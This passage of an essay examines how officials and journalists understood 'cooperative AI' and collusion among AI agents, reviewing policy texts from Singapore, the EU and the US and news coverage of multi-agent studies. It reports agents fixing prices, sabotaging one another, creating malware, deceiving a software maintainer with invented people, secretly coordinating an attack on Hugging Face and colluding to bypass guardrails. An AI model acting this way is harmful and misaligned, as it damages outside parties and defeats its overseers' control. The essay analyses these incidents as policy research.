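A month later, the same centre at NIST started a programme to help agents work with one another. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes the goal as agents that people adopt with confidence, that act securely on their users' behalf, and that "can interoperate smoothly". The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three areas of work: industry-developed standards, open-source agent protocols, and research on agent security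 and identity.

The American government was therefore asking about the dangers of interacting agents and promoting their interaction at almost the same time. This resembles the researchers' two messages, and the officials seem to have had no trouble pursuing both aims. They called them "security" and "interoperability", which sound compatible, whereas "collusion" and "cooperation" can sound like the same thing.

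However, the terms mean different things. Interoperability means that agents can exchange information and use each other's services for any purpose. The lamp shops' agents need it to share delivery vans, but it would help them fix prices just as well. A government could have excellent standards for security and interoperability and still have no view on which agreements between agents it wants.

The table compares the four texts.

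| | Singapore's framework (May 2026) | EU code, safety chapter (2025) | US request on security (January 2026) | US standards initiative (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Organisations that use agents | Developers of the most advanced models | Anyone with relevant expertise | Industry and standards bodies |
| Collusion | Yes, with a pricing example | Yes, without a definition | No | Not among the three areas of work |
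| Miscoordination and conflict | Yes, as two items with examples | Yes, as one item | No | Not among the three areas of work |
| Gains from agents working together | Specialisation, parallel work, separate permissions | None in the lists of risk sources | No question about them | Smooth interoperation |

Government researchers elsewhere have studied too little cooperation as well as too much. A member of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) co-wrote *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, the study in which some agents failed to help one another even though helping would not have disadvantaged them. AISI later documented agents that attacked real organisations during a test. One researcher's co-authorship makes it unlikely that AISI's technical staff know only about collusion, but it does not establish what the British government thinks.

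### How journalists described the studies

Most officials probably read more news than technical reports. Anthropic's August 2026 study is a useful test of which findings make it into the news, because it covered useful coordination, poor coordination, price matching and outright fighting, and headline writers had to choose among them.

The headline of *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»* (Knudsen, 2026), an article on the Norwegian technology site Digi.no, translates roughly as "Tested AI agents' 'cooperation skills': led to price fixing and sabotage". Its word for price fixing is *prissamarbeid*, literally "price cooperation", so the headline uses the word for cooperation twice, once in quotation marks for the ability and once for the cartel. Norwegian readers thus have an everyday word that describes collusion as a kind of cooperation, a point that English-speaking researchers take some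 trouble to explain.

The headline is less helpful about the sabotage. It may mean only that the test ended in sabotage, but a reader could conclude that the agents' skill at cooperating caused it. In Anthropic's experiment, the agents sabotaged each other because their goals were incompatible, and the fights that ended well did so because the agents started to communicate.

Thailand's national computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, presented the same study as one about conflict. Its *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) describes agents that "came into conflict and began attacking one another", and concludes that conflicting instructions and weak controls can lead agents to disrupt other systems. It wrongly describes three groups of agents, when Anthropic used three single agents in each trial. The study contained both a cartel and a fight, and ThaiCERT, a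 government body, put the fight in its headline, so collusion isn't always what people remember. *When AI Agents Clash*, a trade press article, mentioned both in its headline, as "turf wars" and "unintended collusion".

These headlines all leave out failures that were neither a fight nor a cartel. In one experiment, Anthropic's agents shared a system that could handle a limited number of jobs. With no way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. In another experiment, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, for example in a hiring decision, and the facts that pointed to the better option were split among the agents. Groups running on the strongest model, Mythos 5, chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all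 the facts almost always chose correctly.

Better cooperation would have prevented both failures. Anthropic suggests that a central forum where agents could agree on protocols might help with problems like the flooded system. A reader who had seen only the headlines would probably expect the company to recommend keeping agents apart.

Reports of the summer's break-ins used stronger language. Defense One's *AI agents conspired to hack into networks and steal data* (2026) covered AISI's paper for defence readers and described agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that "autonomously collaborated with one another to deceive humans" in a series of tests. The claim of deception is fair, because one agent invented several people to pressure a software maintainer. But "collaborated" overstates what AISI found, since much of the activity came from a single agent and the others mostly reused what earlier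 agents had left behind. Readers could also take the sentence to mean that the two companies' agents had worked together.

"Conspired" suits the attack on Hugging Face much better. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026), a column for the news site Semafor, used the word for OpenAI's agents and reported that about 700 took part. These agents had organised themselves as a group, but the word also suggests a plot to hide things from people, and according to METR that was not their main aim.

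Journalists could use such wording without exaggerating the researchers' language. In its account of the incidents, the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote that OpenAI's agents "secretly coordinated" the attack and that Anthropic's agents "coordinated" while pressuring the maintainer. If readers got too strong an impression of conspiracy, the advocates are partly responsible.

*AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026), also published by Semafor, in September, reported on eight simulations by the company Emergence AI. The article uses "collude" in its headline and "team up" in its first sentence to describe agents getting around safety restrictions. Both terms fit, because nobody wanted the agents to get around the restrictions. The article would show confusion only if it had used "collude" for teamwork that people had asked for.

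The term "cooperative AI" could cause another misunderstanding. The headline of Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) presents helping other agents and obeying people as alternatives. An official who takes "cooperative AI" to mean obedient AI would expect it to follow orders and could be reassured, while one who takes it to mean AI that helps other AI would expect it to disobey and could be alarmed.

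Axios suggests that apparent loyalty between agents may only imitate human behavior. It also reports an objection that the study behind the story treats AI too much like a person, and quotes Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute, who had told *Wired* that "models are just doing weird things". Both objections apply to "cooperate" as much as to "conspire", since each word suggests motives. They have less bearing on policy, because buyers pay the same for a lamp whether the agents intended to collude or only imitated people who did.

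These few reports are not a representative sample of coverage. All of them are about harm, as one would expect, because journalists rarely write about cooperation that goes well, such as two couriers' agents planning their routes.

### A newcomer's confusion

The best first-hand account of confusion about the field comes from a Cooperative AI Foundation staff member, in the post *Cooperative AI*. The staff member had collected six descriptions of the field while preparing for the job interview. One was about research that helps "humans and machines" improve their joint welfare, another was about building agents with the abilities that cooperation requires, and a third was about tools that foster cooperation in whole populations. The staff member could not tell from the six descriptions what cooperative AI was and was not. After almost a year in the job, they concluded that they had not missed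 anything, because researchers were still debating the field's boundaries.

The staff member also struggled to see how cooperative AI differed from alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people want. The foundation's idea of "cooperative intelligence" sounded like another name for alignment, since it combined achieving one's goals with promoting the welfare of society. This confusion resembles mistaking cooperative AI for obedient AI. The prisoner's dilemma helped because it showed that aligning each agent with its own principal is not enough. The staff member then defined cooperative AI to exclude aligning one system with one set of values.

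One well-informed commenter under the post had heard the message about cooperation but missed the one about collusion, the opposite of forgetting miscoordination and conflict. This reader worried that cooperative AI systems might collude to defeat a safety measure, and had assumed that hardly anyone was working on this. The reader had mentioned the worry to a couple of researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and it had seemed new to them too. The staff member replied that detecting and preventing collusion was already a priority in the foundation's grant call. Another commenter had spent weeks trying to understand the field and still wanted to know what its researchers did.

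This is one person's testimony, with a few comments from people who were already interested. They had more time and motivation than most officials, so what puzzled them would probably puzzle an official too. But the post predates the foundation's introductory course, which may have cleared up some of the confusion. The staff member and the commenters found the name vague and the abilities dangerous, but none of them complained that it was contradictory to promote cooperation while studying collusion.

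### The verdict on each confusion

No official explains in this material how they understood either message, but the material can still affect how plausible some of the four confusions are.

The name "cooperative AI" has confused people, but the only testimony comes from people outside government, who confused the field with alignment. There is no evidence here of an official mistaking it for diplomacy or obedience. Some officials have probably been puzzled, though, because the name's vagueness is well documented and someone used to the EU code's "Principle of Cooperation" could easily take it to mean diplomacy. The damage is likely to be small, because the foundation tends to write "multi-agent" when it asks governments for something, and where it does use the older name, one sentence of explanation would prevent most misunderstandings.

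The official texts do not support treating all cooperation between agents as collusion. IMDA describes teams of agents in neutral terms and uses "collusion" only for cases like price fixing. Journalists used dramatic words, but mostly for behaviour that people had good reason not to want. When they got it wrong, as Defense One did, they overstated how closely the agents had worked together.

The closest example of mistaking ordinary teamwork for collusion comes from research. *Colosseum* describes an agent as colluding unprompted when it divided up tasks with its partner to avoid duplicates. If officials do start making this mistake, they may get the idea from studies like this one.

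Of the possible confusions, forgetting miscoordination and conflict has the most evidence against it. Singapore and the EU list both alongside collusion, and ThaiCERT took conflict to be the main lesson of a study that also contained a cartel. The first draft of the EU code is the only official text that fits the hypothesis, and the next version corrected the omission. The American request does not fit because it left out collusion as well.

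Listing the three problems is weak evidence of understanding them, though. Someone can copy the terms from a paper without being able to tell the problems apart, and IMDA's examples suggest that even careful writers find this difficult. A better test will be whether governments fund work on all three. If a regulator's evaluations look for cartels but never check whether agents miss deals that would benefit everyone, it will be neglecting miscoordination and conflict in practice, even if its documents list them.

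Official texts up to the middle of 2026 suggest that governments did not become suspicious of all coordination between agents. Singapore advised organisations to use several narrow agents in place of one powerful one, and the American government set out to make agents work together more smoothly. The EU code mentions interaction between AI systems only as a possible source of risk, but it does not tell companies to prevent such interaction. Mallah's proposal to distrust advanced agents by default comes closest to general suspicion. He wrote it for an advocacy organisation, and he seems to have chosen this default deliberately rather than out of confusion.

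However, all four official texts predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Since then, officials have read about agents that colluded against the people in charge of them. A regulator who reacted by keeping agents apart might understand both messages but give more weight to the warning. The next official texts should make this easier to judge. IMDA calls its framework a living document, and NIST has promised research and guidelines from its standards initiative. If IMDA withdrew its advice to use several agents, or NIST stopped promoting protocols that connect them, that would be the first clear sign that the warnings had outweighed the case for cooperation.
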